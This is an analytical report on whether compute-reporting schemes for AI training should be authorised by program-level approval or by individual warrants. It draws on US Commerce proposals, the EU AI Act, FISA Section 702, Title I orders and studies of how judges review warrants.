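# Program approval or individual warrants: how compute-reporting schemes could be authorized

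## What compute reporting is and what it means to approve it

Compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a government about large uses of computing power, or about the customers behind them. "Compute" is the AI industry's word for the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in specialized chips or in operations, which are single calculations, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. The reporting duty can fall on the company that develops a model or on the company that rents out the machines. It usually starts at a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations in one training run.

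Such a scheme may need approval from an independent body, such as a court. If so, that body could give approval separately for each company the government wants to know about, or it could approve the whole scheme and let officials decide individual cases. Intelligence agencies have worked under both arrangements.

### Why governments want to know

A model acquires its abilities through training. In a training run, software processes an enormous amount of data, much of it text and images from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers as it goes. The developer then deploys the model by running many copies of it to answer users. Training uses more compute than any other part of building a model, and a frontier run can occupy tens of thousands of chips in one data center. Because that hardware is so expensive, many developers rent it from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft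 and Google.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for monitoring hardware. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. A large cluster of them uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Anyone with access to the machines can also measure how much computing they do. Measurability and concentration matter most for a reporting scheme, since a rule that binds a few cloud providers reaches a large share of the big users.

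*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares the provider to a bank, which already checks its customers' identities and reports suspicious transactions. The paper would extend the duty to AI companies that run their own data centers, so that no developer could avoid it by calling its training "internal" use.

Compute is an imperfect sign of danger, though. Sastry and colleagues concede that a small, specialized model can be dangerous even if it uses little compute, and that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms make the same chips more productive. They also warn that a careless scheme could compromise personal privacy, expose commercial secrets, or shift too much power to a central authority.

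### Three layers of information

How intrusive a scheme is depends mostly on what the report contains. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis, distinguishes measurements of computing, records about the customer, and the material the customer stores or processes.

**Usage figures** are the least revealing layer. A cloud provider knows how many chips of each type a customer rented, and for how many hours, because it bills for them. It also tracks power draw and network traffic to keep the machines running properly. Heim and colleagues judge that the billing data would be very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify.

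Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. Over those 8.64 million seconds, the chips could perform at most 20,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million, or about 1.7 × 10^26, operations, which is above a threshold of 10^26. But chips rarely run at full speed. If these averaged 40 percent of their maximum, the real total was about 7 × 10^25, below the threshold. Billing records therefore give only an upper limit, and a better estimate requires data on how heavily the customer used the chips.

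Even an exact total doesn't show what the customer used the computing for. The same amount could go into one giant training run, a hundred small ones, or answering users day to day. Providers can try to tell these apart by the pattern of activity on the machines. In one line of research that Heim and colleagues review, software trained on such patterns sorted AI workloads among ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that this accuracy may be too low when a mistake means reporting the wrong customer to a regulator, and real data centers are messier than the research setting.

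**Customer identity** covers customers' names, addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from. Providers already hold this too, although a determined customer can fake much of it or hide behind a shell company. An official who sees only usage figures knows that somebody probably trained something large, and adding identity data shows who did it and who paid. A US rule proposed in 2024 would have required providers to report both kinds of data to the Commerce Department when foreign customers trained certain large models.

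**Content** is the code, the training data and the model itself. Cloud providers mostly cannot see it, by design. Customers can encrypt their files and keep the keys. They can also buy "confidential computing", in which the hardware isolates the work so that even the data center's operator cannot read the data during processing. A duty to report content could force providers to build a way into systems they sell as closed to them. Lu expects the serious constitutional objections to arise over content, with far fewer over usage and billing records.

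But content is also the most useful layer. Two training runs of the same size look alike from outside, though one may produce a harmless model and the other a dangerous one. Lu writes that the less regulators receive, the less compute oversight may be worth. This encourages deeper reporting, which a scheme's official description can conceal. Under the 2024 US proposal, providers would have flagged training runs partly based on what the resulting model might be able to do, but it was unclear how they would know this. An approver who consents to "reports of large training runs" has to find out which layers that phrase includes.

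### One target or a whole scheme

Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them to the government. They suggest that in many cases a provider should hold its records and release them only when existing law requires it, for instance in response to a warrant. For a large training run, regulators might instead require the provider to report without waiting for a request. Automatic reporting lacks the judge's review of an individual customer that comes with a warrant, so any independent check would have to be added elsewhere.

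An individual order is the familiar way to authorize a search. Suppose a detective believes that a tenant of a storage warehouse keeps stolen bicycles in locker 114. She takes her evidence, such as a witness statement, to a judge, who decides whether it amounts to probable cause, meaning a reasonable, factual basis for the belief that can fall well short of proof. If it does, the detective may open only locker 114.

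Intelligence cases follow the same outline. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which works mostly in secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), an ordinary application to the court requires the government to identify or describe the target, swear to the facts behind its suspicion, explain what it wants to collect and for how long, and propose rules for handling Americans' information. To approve it, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

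Under program approval, a judge approves a plan for searches instead of each search. For example, the police might ask the judge once a year to approve a plan for opening lockers. The plan states its purpose (recovering stolen art), the categories of tenant it covers (dealers who live abroad), and written rules on how officers choose a locker, who may read the inventory and when officers must destroy it. The judge reads the plan, perhaps demands changes, and signs it. For the next twelve months, officers choose which lockers to open without asking the judge about each one.

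The best-known real example is Section 702 of FISA, under which US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the compelled help of communications companies. The court approves written rules and categories of intelligence for up to a year at a time, without issuing an order for each target. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) explains that the court can renew these rules, but only Congress can extend the law behind them. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes Congress as still fighting over renewal in November.

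Under program approval, agency employees still make individual decisions about whom to target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from a US government watchdog, stresses that agencies must select each Section 702 target individually.

A FISC judge faced this issue in 2007, before Section 702 existed. The government wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) itself to decide which overseas telephone numbers and email addresses terrorists were using, and to begin collecting at once. The court's probable-cause finding would concern the terrorist organizations in general. One judge agreed to this in January, but when the government asked for a renewal in March, a different judge refused to grant it in the form submitted.

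The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order and Memorandum Opinion* explains most clearly what can go wrong with approval in general terms. Organizations communicate only through particular people using particular phone numbers. A finding that a terrorist group exists and uses telephones is equally true whichever number the NSA picks, so it "could not possibly restrain" the choice. The government offered to report new numbers to the court every 30 days, with a brief summary of its reasons, and the court could then order it to stop. The judge held that reports after the fact could not replace the finding that the law required beforehand.

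The ruling concerned a particular statute, and the judge said that Congress might reasonably find the existing rules too burdensome for numbers used overseas. Congress changed the law that August and enacted Section 702 the following year, making program approval lawful for this kind of surveillance. Even so, as the judge pointed out, a general finding does nothing to control a specific choice. Program approval can therefore control anything only through the limits in the written rules and what the court does when agencies break them.

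### Four tests for an approval

When the approver never sees a person's case, its approval controls different things in different schemes. Four tests help to identify what it controls in each.

The judge in the locker case sees a witness statement about one tenant, while a program approver sees a purpose, some categories and a set of rules, and perhaps also figures, sample cases or a history of violations. For compute reporting, the text of a rule could be nearly useless on its own. An approver who reads "all training runs above 10^26 operations" cannot tell whether the rule covers a dozen companies or several hundred, how providers will estimate the operations, or how often those estimates will be wrong.

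An approver is less likely to refuse a program than a single warrant, because refusing a program may shut all of it down, while refusing a warrant leaves other investigations unaffected. The 2007 judge felt this pressure. After finding the application unlawful, the judge still let the government seek an extension to the end of May, partly because it would be hard to stop surveillance of the numbers already on the list. An approver has more power if it can reject part of a program, for example by allowing reports of usage and identity but forbidding demands for content, or if it can make approval conditional on changes. The FISC has often required such changes under Section 702, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

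**What does the approver learn afterwards?** The approver needs evidence of whether officials follow the written rules, and it matters who gathers that evidence. The monthly summaries that the government offered in 2007 would have come from the agency whose choices they were meant to justify, and the court would have had no further occasion to review a number after the first report on it. Under Section 702, however, the court examines each agency's compliance record before it renews approval. An approver of compute reporting would need something similar, such as a count of the customers whom providers reported by mistake.

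A compute-reporting scheme could wrongly cover a person, such as a company that rents thousands of AI chips to simulate the weather. Scientific computing sometimes runs on the same hardware as AI, so a provider's software could mistake the simulation for a training run and send the company's name, bank details and login addresses to a government office. "Person" includes companies here because US surveillance law counts American corporations, along with citizens and permanent residents, as "U.S. persons" entitled to stronger protection.

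With an individual order, a judge might notice the error before anything happens, although in intelligence cases the judge hears only the government's side. Program approval removes that chance, so the company depends on whatever the scheme provides later, such as an audit that happens to pick its file, a notice that it was reported, or a way to have the record corrected or deleted. Heim and colleagues would answer that a high threshold exposes very few customers to such mistakes, nearly all of them large businesses. That makes the error rarer and probably less harmful than the interception of someone's private messages, but it doesn't help the weather company, which may never find out that the government has its name on a list.

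## Which compute-reporting schemes exist and whom they cover

Of the main compute-reporting schemes that governments have drafted, only the European Union's is in force as of December 2026. The United States published two detailed proposals in 2024, but the next president revoked the order on which most of their provisions were based. The American drafts are still worth reading closely because the Commerce Department specified who would report, what they would report and how many companies it expected to cover.

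### Cloud companies as record keepers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's proposal for cloud providers, began as a measure against hackers. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. A foreign attacker could rent an American server, use it to break into an American company's network, and move to another rented server before investigators identified the customer. Foreign resellers, which buy cloud capacity and rent it to others, made tracing harder because they may not record who their own customers are. When Commerce asked for comments later that year, some people replied that the checks would fail because capable attackers know how to get past identity verification.

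In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying the "know your customer" duty that banks have to US cloud providers. Providers would check customers who bought compute above a threshold, keep records on them, and report the high-risk ones to the government. The threshold would change with the technology so that it continued to cover frontier developers but not ordinary customers. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can cut off rented compute at any time, but a seller cannot easily take back a chip.

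Heim and colleagues developed this idea the next year in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes the cloud provider as a record keeper, holding information about customers and their usage, and as a verifier, checking what customers do with the machines. President Biden had already signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, directing the Commerce Department to require reports on foreign customers' large training runs. In January 2024 the department combined this reporting requirement with the older plan for identifying customers in a single proposal.

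The combined proposal departed from Egan and Heim's design in one important way: the duty to identify customers had no compute threshold.

### Identifying every foreign customer

The identification duty would have applied to any US company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It would also have covered free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. A foreign student renting one small server for a month would have faced the same checks as a company renting thousands of AI chips.

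Before opening a foreign customer's account, the provider would collect:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each login as the account was used

The provider would also collect identifying details on the customer's "beneficial owners," the individuals who control the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. The provider would verify these identities, with documents or by other means, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The Commerce Department decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought they would burden providers and add little.

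A provider can't tell which applicants are foreign without asking all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expected providers to collect basic details from every prospective customer, including Americans. Once a provider established that a customer and all its owners were US persons, the rest of the scheme would not apply to that account.

Most of this information would have stayed with the provider. Each year, the provider would have sent Commerce a certification describing how it verified customers and detected large training runs. The certification would also have included the total number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider had failed to verify. Commerce could have demanded a copy of the provider's written procedures within ten days and requested an audit. But an investigator who wanted a customer's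 file would have had to ask the provider for it. In that respect, the proposal matched the record-keeper role that Heim and colleagues described.

### Reporting foreign training runs

For training runs, by contrast, providers would give customers' names to the government without being asked. A provider would have 15 days to report once it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look. Foreign resellers would report to their US provider, which would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

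Each report would contain the identity and payment details listed above, including login times, along with the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the chip model. It would also describe how the trained model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were kept secure, and list any breach in the past four years that exposed weights or source code. Little of this security information appears on a cloud bill, so a provider would probably have had to ask the customer for some of it.

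The duty could also arise in less obvious ways. For example, an American cloud company that invested in a foreign startup and paid part of the money in computing credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the startup would use the credits to train a covered model. An American startup doing the same work on the same machines would not have appeared in any report. A run that began below the technical limits could also become reportable partway through, if the developer changed the training procedure or learned that the model was more capable than expected.

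Commerce had not decided how large a model had to be to require a report. It planned to publish the technical conditions later and said only that they might include a quantity of compute. WSGR, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned in February 2024 that a broad definition could require reports on nearly every foreign party training an AI model. It also noted that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. A cautious provider would report whenever it was unsure, given the vague definition and the severe penalties.

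That would be a problem for the weather company in the earlier example, if it were foreign. The proposal required a provider to correct an inaccurate report within 15 days of discovering the error, but the company would be the most likely to spot the error, and it could do so only if it knew the report existed. The proposal's definition of an identification program includes notifying customers about the disclosure of their information, but its detailed requirements for those programs don't set a deadline for the notice or specify its contents.

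### Developers and owners of large clusters

Commerce's second proposal put the duty on American developers themselves. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, September 2024) would require a company to report if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, planned one within six months, or acquired or built a very large computing cluster. The duty would also apply to universities, research centers and individuals.

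The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips from the earlier example, which each perform 10^15 operations per second. The example's cluster of 20,000 chips would be one-fifth of the reportable size. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would need about 29 days to complete 10^26 operations.

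Companies would email the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter, only to identify the relevant activities. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. Answers to any follow-up questions would be due within seven days. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The proposal listed four topics for the questions:

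- training activities and the security around them
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The last of the four topics is very broad, and the rule also allowed questions outside them. Anyone approving this text would know which companies had to report but only roughly what they might have to hand over. The answers could also reveal more than usage figures, since test results describe what a model can do.

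Companies' reports would be confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep the country able to supply its military. The act forbids publishing the information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defense. The act also gave the Commerce Department the legal power to demand the reports, which is why the department justified them partly by the military's need for reliable AI. The department planned to run the scheme under its existing paperwork clearance for surveys of defense-related industries, and judged that the extra work required no change to that clearance.

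Commerce had already collected some of this information before proposing the rule. According to the Federal Register notice, it sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The US government has therefore required reporting on frontier AI at least once, although the quarterly system remained a proposal.

### What became of the American proposals

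President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, as Lu recounts. This removed the instruction behind both the developers' quarterly reports and the cloud providers' reports on training runs. The revocation did not affect the plan to identify foreign customers, which rested on Trump's own 2021 order.

Neither proposal appears to have been finalized. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the cloud proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The U.S. Congress' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a House draft dated January 11, would direct Commerce to make cloud providers verify foreign customers, in order to find out whether certain foreign entities were using American data centers to train AI models. Members of Congress would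 have had little reason to draft it if the 2024 rule were already in force.

Commerce addressed remote computing again in November 2026, this time through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as a significant increase in scrutiny of sales to outside data centers.

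The new BIS rule on remote access to GPUs is mainly a licensing system. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company itself is. The rule took effect on November 19.

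The chip export licensing rule includes a narrow reporting duty. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a license, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Exporters who use the exception must report those transactions. The reports cover where hardware goes, and the duty applies regardless of the size of any training run conducted with it. But the licensing rule may push data centers toward know-your-customer checks, because an operator can't tell whether it serves a Chinese-owned company without finding out who owns its customers.

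### The European notification

The EU's AI Act puts its reporting duty on the company that develops a model and offers it in Europe. As Lu notes, the Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risk", which carry stricter obligations. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Developers report once per model, not quarterly, and cloud providers do not have to report on their customers.

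A developer can argue in its notification that its model, despite its size, does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk when nobody has reported it. It must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. The notification duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later.

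The European threshold is a tenth of the one that Commerce proposed for developers. The cluster of 20,000 chips, running at 40 percent of its maximum, would reach the European threshold in about two weeks and the American one in almost five months. The developer of the 100-day run in the earlier example would have to notify Brussels by about the end of the fourth week, but would have had nothing to report to Washington under the September proposal, even when the run was complete.

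### A handful of firms or every foreign account

Commerce estimated how many companies each of its proposals would affect. The Act itself contains no such figure for the European duty.

| Duty | Companies reporting | Customers covered | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying cloud customers (January 2024) | 20 to 1,837 | 100 to 1,000 new foreign accounts per company each year | 245,229 hours to learn the rules, set up the checks and begin them |
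| Reporting foreign training runs (January 2024) | 6 to 1,378 | No estimate; threshold not set | 20 minutes per report |
| Reporting by developers and cluster owners (September 2024) | 0 to 15 | None; companies report on themselves | 5,000 hours a year in total |
| EU notification | No estimate in the Act | None; developers report on their own models | No estimate in the Act |

Multiplying Commerce's figures for customer identification gives between 2,000 and about 1.8 million new foreign accounts a year. The upper figure is roughly 900 times the lower, so the range is barely an estimate. The upper figure assumes that all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers also resell cloud services, which Commerce thought unlikely for most of them. But the calculation also assumes 1,000 new foreign accounts a year per company, which is surely too low for one the size of Amazon or Microsoft, and it leaves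 out existing accounts. The range of 6 to 1,378 for training-run reports is also loose, because it includes companies that would only handle paperwork from foreign resellers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made an arithmetic error in estimating the cost of its own workload. It multiplied 500 notifications by two staff members, ten hours each and $102.30 an hour, which comes to $1,023,000, but it printed $409,200. It also didn't explain how many of the 500 would be reports on training runs. Someone asked to approve the scheme would need the correct total and that breakdown.

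Much of the work could have fallen on small companies. Four large providers dominate the cloud market, according to Commerce, but about 99 percent of the resellers in its upper estimate have fewer than 500 employees. The i2Coalition, a trade group of cloud providers, data centers and web hosts, most of them small or medium-sized, responded to the proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Commerce estimated the total cost to industry at between $270,000 and $172 million a year.

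The September proposal would have reached far fewer companies because so few could afford that much compute. Commerce described the 15 or fewer companies it would cover as well-resourced technology companies, and wrote that its threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. It expected the number of companies to grow as AI advanced, unless it raised the thresholds. The count would therefore probably be higher in 2026, but a scheme like this would still cover only a small number of companies.

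The duties differ in coverage because they had different purposes. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a compute threshold would exempt the people the 2021 order was meant to find. Commerce likewise rejected an exemption for small providers because attackers could use those providers. A high threshold can, however, limit reporting to frontier AI developers. The January proposal added AI reporting to a plan against hackers, combining a duty that might concern a few dozen training runs with one that covered every foreign account.

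No court has to approve any of these schemes before it takes effect. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes the rules after public comment, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget must approve the collection of information. In the EU, legislators wrote the reporting duty into the AI Act, and the Commission administers it.

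## Individual orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

A legislature that wanted judges to check compute reports one company at a time could copy Title I of FISA, which since 1978 has required individual court orders for most national-security wiretaps inside the United States. Judges working under Title I have refused outright to let the FBI use at least one surveillance technique. They have also approved four orders to surveil the same American based on applications that left out important facts.

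### From application to order

Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer at a chip company, a US citizen, of passing designs to a foreign intelligence service, and wants to read his email. An agent writes an application, swears to it, and obtains the Attorney General's approval. The US Code requires the application to include thirteen items, among them the engineer's identity, or a description if the FBI doesn't know his name.

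The central item is a sworn statement of the facts supporting the belief that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power. The statement must also give facts supporting the belief that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" the FBI wants to monitor, such as a phone number or an email account. To monitor the engineer's work email, personal email and phone, the FBI needs facts that connect a foreign power or its agent to each one.

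In its application, the FBI must also describe the information it is looking for, state whether agents need to enter a building, and report what happened to any earlier application about the same people or places. It must propose minimization procedures, which are rules for keeping and sharing what it collects. Because the engineer is American, it must summarize the investigative techniques it has already tried. A senior national security official certifies that foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the surveillance and that normal techniques could not reasonably obtain the information.

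Under the next provision, the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the judge must find probable cause for both beliefs and check that the minimization procedures meet the legal definition. The judge cannot consider an American a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech. The judge has much less say over whether the surveillance is necessary. If the target is American, the judge can reject the official's certification only when it is "clearly erroneous". If the target is a foreigner, the application only has to include the certification.

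The judge can demand more information or change the order, but must grant it if the application meets all the requirements. An order against the engineer lasts up to 90 days, after which the FBI has to apply again. An order against a foreign government, or a foreign agent who is not a US person, can last up to a year.

When the FBI can't say in advance which accounts a target will use, the judge can let it begin monitoring a new one and explain its reasons to the court afterwards, normally within ten days. This resembles the after-the-fact reports that the government offered in 2007, except that a judge has already found probable cause about this particular person. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance without an order, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for one within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance ends, and the government generally cannot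 use the results as evidence.

*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide by the privacy group EPIC, notes that the target, here the engineer, gets no chance to appear and no notice that the order exists. He might find out if prosecutors wanted to use the results against him, but that is rare. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, counted six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it intended to use certain FISA information.

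### A few hundred orders a year

The count of six proceedings comes from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which also gives the number of orders and targets. These totals combine Title I surveillance, physical searches, and surveillance of Americans abroad, all of which required individual findings of probable cause.

| Year | Orders | Estimated targets | Targets who were US persons |
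|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 352 | 759 | 57 |
| 2024 | 342 | 602 | 59 |
| 2025 | 278 | 606 | 49 |

One order can cover several targets, and ODNI counts each renewal as a new order and includes refusals in the total, so the total does not equal the number of people targeted or applications approved. Still, the eleven judges, who also sit on ordinary federal courts, together make a few hundred decisions a year.

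Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly 600 times as many as all the individual orders combined. That difference matters more now that Section 702 has expired. Unless Congress revives it, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target once the existing court orders run out, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The refusal of January 2025

The FISC rarely publishes a refusal, but one it issued on January 28, 2025 shows that requiring individual orders can prevent surveillance. The FBI's request to use a classified surveillance technique under Title I raised new legal questions, so the court appointed an *amicus curiae*, an outside expert who advises judges, before denying the request. According to ODNI (2025), which released a redacted version of the opinion that July, the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent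 was using, or about to use, each of the facilities it wanted to monitor.

An earlier case, from 2020, helps explain the word "each". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, Judge Rosemary Collyer considered an FBI application that covered three phone numbers. She read "facility" broadly, against the advice of the experts she had appointed, and chose to assess the numbers one at a time rather than as a group.

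Whether the court tests the numbers individually or as a group can change the result. Suppose the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the target uses each number, and that the three likelihoods are independent. Each number might pass on its own, but the chance that he uses all three is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, which would probably fail. Judge Collyer reasoned that a group test would merely lead the government to file three separate applications. Under her approach, the standard stays the same however many numbers the FBI puts in one application, and a strong case for one number can't make up for a weak case for another.

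The 2025 refusal rested on the same clause. In the warehouse example, the judge may accept that an art dealer is a thief and still refuse to let the police open a row of lockers without evidence that he uses each one. The redactions hide the technique, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it would have affected. But the judge stopped it before it began because the facts about particular places were missing. Under program approval, no judge would have looked at those facts in advance.

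### What the judges were not told about Carter Page

In October 2016, the FBI obtained a Title I order against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. The court renewed the order three times, and a different judge signed each of the four orders. The surveillance lasted most of a year.

The Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page and published his findings in December 2019. He found 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI left out that another US agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and that Page had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, including one that the FBI cited in the application as a reason to suspect him. The FBI also relied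 on reports by a former British intelligence officer, Christopher Steele. When agents interviewed Steele's main source in January 2017, the source gave them reason to doubt the reports, but the FBI left this out of the last two applications.

Before the final renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to state that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty. The Inspector General found no documents or testimony showing that political bias caused the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later told the court that at least the last two orders had lacked probable cause.

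All four judges had an individual case before them, with a named target and sworn facts. But a judge who sees only the government's side can't notice when the government leaves out a fact. Page himself could easily have told them about his work with the other agency.

The Inspector General then selected 29 applications that targeted Americans to check whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI's Woods Procedures, adopted in 2001, require agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020, he reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the applications, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or statements without proper support. They averaged about 20 problems each, and one had roughly 65.

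His full audit, in September 2021, found more than 400 failures to follow the procedures across the 29 applications. The FBI had also checked its records on more than 7,000 applications that the court had approved since 2015, and found at least 179 cases in which the supporting file was missing or incomplete.

The audits show that for years agents swore to facts that the FBI had not properly checked, and that the court had not detected the problem by reading the applications. They don't show that most of the surveillance was unjustified. A statement without a supporting document may still be true, and many of the errors were small, such as a wrong date. The Justice Department judged only a handful of the errors important and considered the orders valid. The Page applications look much worse than the typical one.

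Congress responded in 2024 by amending Title I. An application must now include any information the applicant has that might count against the government's case. The applicant must also certify that the department's lawyers know of anything that could cast doubt on the application's accuracy. Applications must clearly label claims from the press or a political organization and explain how investigators corroborated them. The same judge should normally hear every renewal against an American, which might have helped in Page's case. According to ODNI, the court must also appoint attorneys to review applications, and agencies must discipline employees who deliberately mislead the court.

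These rules make an omission harder to excuse, but most of them depend on an agent recognizing a fact that weakens the application and passing it on. Congress left it to the Attorney General to write the procedures for checking case files, so the department that files the applications also organizes the main check on their accuracy.

### Three minutes in Utah

The FISC is a small, specialized court. Most American warrants come from ordinary judges who handle police requests between other cases, and there is surprisingly little data on how they do it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, is the largest study. It covers 33,465 applications that Utah police officers filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020, and nearly 120 judges and magistrates. The system recorded when a judge opened each application and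 when the judge decided on it, so the researchers could compare the time spent on an application with its length.

Judges approved 93.56 percent of applications at the first attempt and 98.14 percent in the end, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Jotwell notes that the first figure would be lower if it included applications that officers withdrew before a judge could review them.

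The review times are more troubling. Judges took a median of three minutes to open an application, read it, decide and send back the warrant, and one in ten reviews took a minute or less. Based on the length of the documents, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish reading at least half of the warrants they approved. The result held up when the researchers considered several innocent explanations, such as repeated boilerplate and the simple warrants used to test suspected drunk drivers. In a random sample of the warrants, they found some that were unconstitutionally vague and others with errors the judge should have caught.

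Outcomes also depended on which judge was on duty. Some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times as long, perhaps partly because "probable cause" has no agreed meaning. In a 1982 survey that the article cites, 166 judges defined it as between 10 and 90 percent certainty, with an average of about 45.

Members of the Utah judiciary have disputed the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The researchers themselves reject the view that judges sign everything without looking, because officers had to revise some applications before a judge would approve them.

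### What a high approval rate can tell you

Critics often cite high approval rates as proof that a court is a rubber stamp. Defenders answer that officers prepare strong applications because a judge will read them. An officer who brings a weak case wastes time and loses credibility with a judge who will see the next application. Probable cause is also a fairly low bar.

Suppose investigators consider 1,000 searches, drop 300 because they expect a judge to refuse, and submit the other 700. If the judge refuses 14 of those, the approval rate is 98 percent, even though the need for approval has prevented 314 searches. A judge who signed 98 percent of applications without reading them would have the same approval rate but might prevent almost no searches.

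The FISC's approval rate for 2025 depends on whether final applications or drafts are counted. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and that the court approved all of them. But the government has to submit a draft at least a week before it wants a decision, and it can revise or withdraw the draft after hearing the court's concerns. The office that administers the federal courts counts these drafts, including those for physical searches. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157 as proposed. Of the other 100, it modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

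The January refusal, for example, cannot be part of a count in which the court approved every final application. The most likely explanation is that the government submitted the request in 2024, since the courts' office separately lists one application from that year that received final action in 2025.

The draft figures are good evidence that the FISC reviews applications and doesn't simply sign them. They don't prove that every change mattered, because a change can be trivial, and the Department of Justice notes that drafts change for various reasons. The Utah evidence suggests less careful review, because three minutes is very little time to read an application carefully, however strong it is.

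The pressures on judges also tend to favor approval. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe judges who are short of time, hear from only one side, deal repeatedly with the same officers, and rarely learn whether a search found what the officer expected. Later challenges seldom correct their decisions. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases, defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69 percent. Intelligence targets are even less able to challenge an order, since few ever learn that it existed.

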